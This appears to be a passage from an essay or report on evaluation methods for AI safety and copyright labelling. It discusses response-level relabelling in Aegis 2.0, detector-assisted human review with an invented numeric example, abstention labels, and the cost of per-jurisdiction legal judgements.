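Aegis 2.0 provides one such test. Its annotators labelled whole conversations, so a polite refusal to help with a crime could be labelled "unsafe" because of the user's request. When people had marked a conversation unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models decide whether the response itself was harmful. This step raised the classifier's scores on two test sets from 0.51 and 0.52 to at least 0.75 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same correction should help with copyright, because a user who asks for a whole song and gets a refusal hasn't received any copied text.

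Some evidence also supports running outputs through a detector before a person reviews them. In the Penn State study, researchers who checked Turnitin's matches found plagiarism in about four times as many assignments as the grader had found alone. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on infringement in chatbot outputs.

Such a test would have to measure how often raters err on the responses a detector sends them, and how many infringing responses the detector misses. In the invented example, suppose a detector sends raters 400 of the 10,000 responses, including 90 of the 100 that infringe. If the raters' error rates stay the same, they make 54 correct flags and about 16 wrong ones. But the 310 lawful responses all contain matching text, so they are much harder to clear. If the raters wrongly flag 40% of them, they make 124 wrong flags, and only 30% of all flags are right. That is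 still better than the 11% without the detector, but raters never see the ten infringing responses it missed.

Letting raters abstain is already common. Aegis 2.0 has a "Needs Caution" label for unclear cases, and a majority of raters chose it for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled samples (13%). For training, however, Ghosh and colleagues converted all of these to "safe" and left the stricter alternative for later work, so their results don't show whether abstention produces better labels. For copyright, sending unclear cases to a lawyer would make more sense than giving them all the same label.

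Raters could describe the facts and leave the legal judgment to lawyers, but this is still only a proposal. The rater would record the source, the number of matching words, whether the response names the author and whether it discusses the quotation. The lawyer would then judge the use without having to search for the source. MLCommons has tried something similar for suicide and self-harm, asking psychiatric experts to assess responses for problems that ordinary annotators may miss. An experiment on copyright could give one group of lawyers the raters' notes and another group the full outputs, then compare their verdicts and the time they took.

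Separate labels for each jurisdiction are also untested. AILuminate treats all places alike, and its guidelines follow American cultural norms. A developer would need 3,600 judgements to label 300 outputs under the laws of four countries, with three lawyers for each country. That would cost about $57,600 at Yang and colleagues' estimate of $16 per judgement, and probably more, because a fair use question can take longer than choosing the better of two documents. The developer should keep the raters' factual notes with these labels so that when a court changes the law, as the CJEU did with pastiche, the lawyers can revise the affected labels without anyone looking for the songs again.
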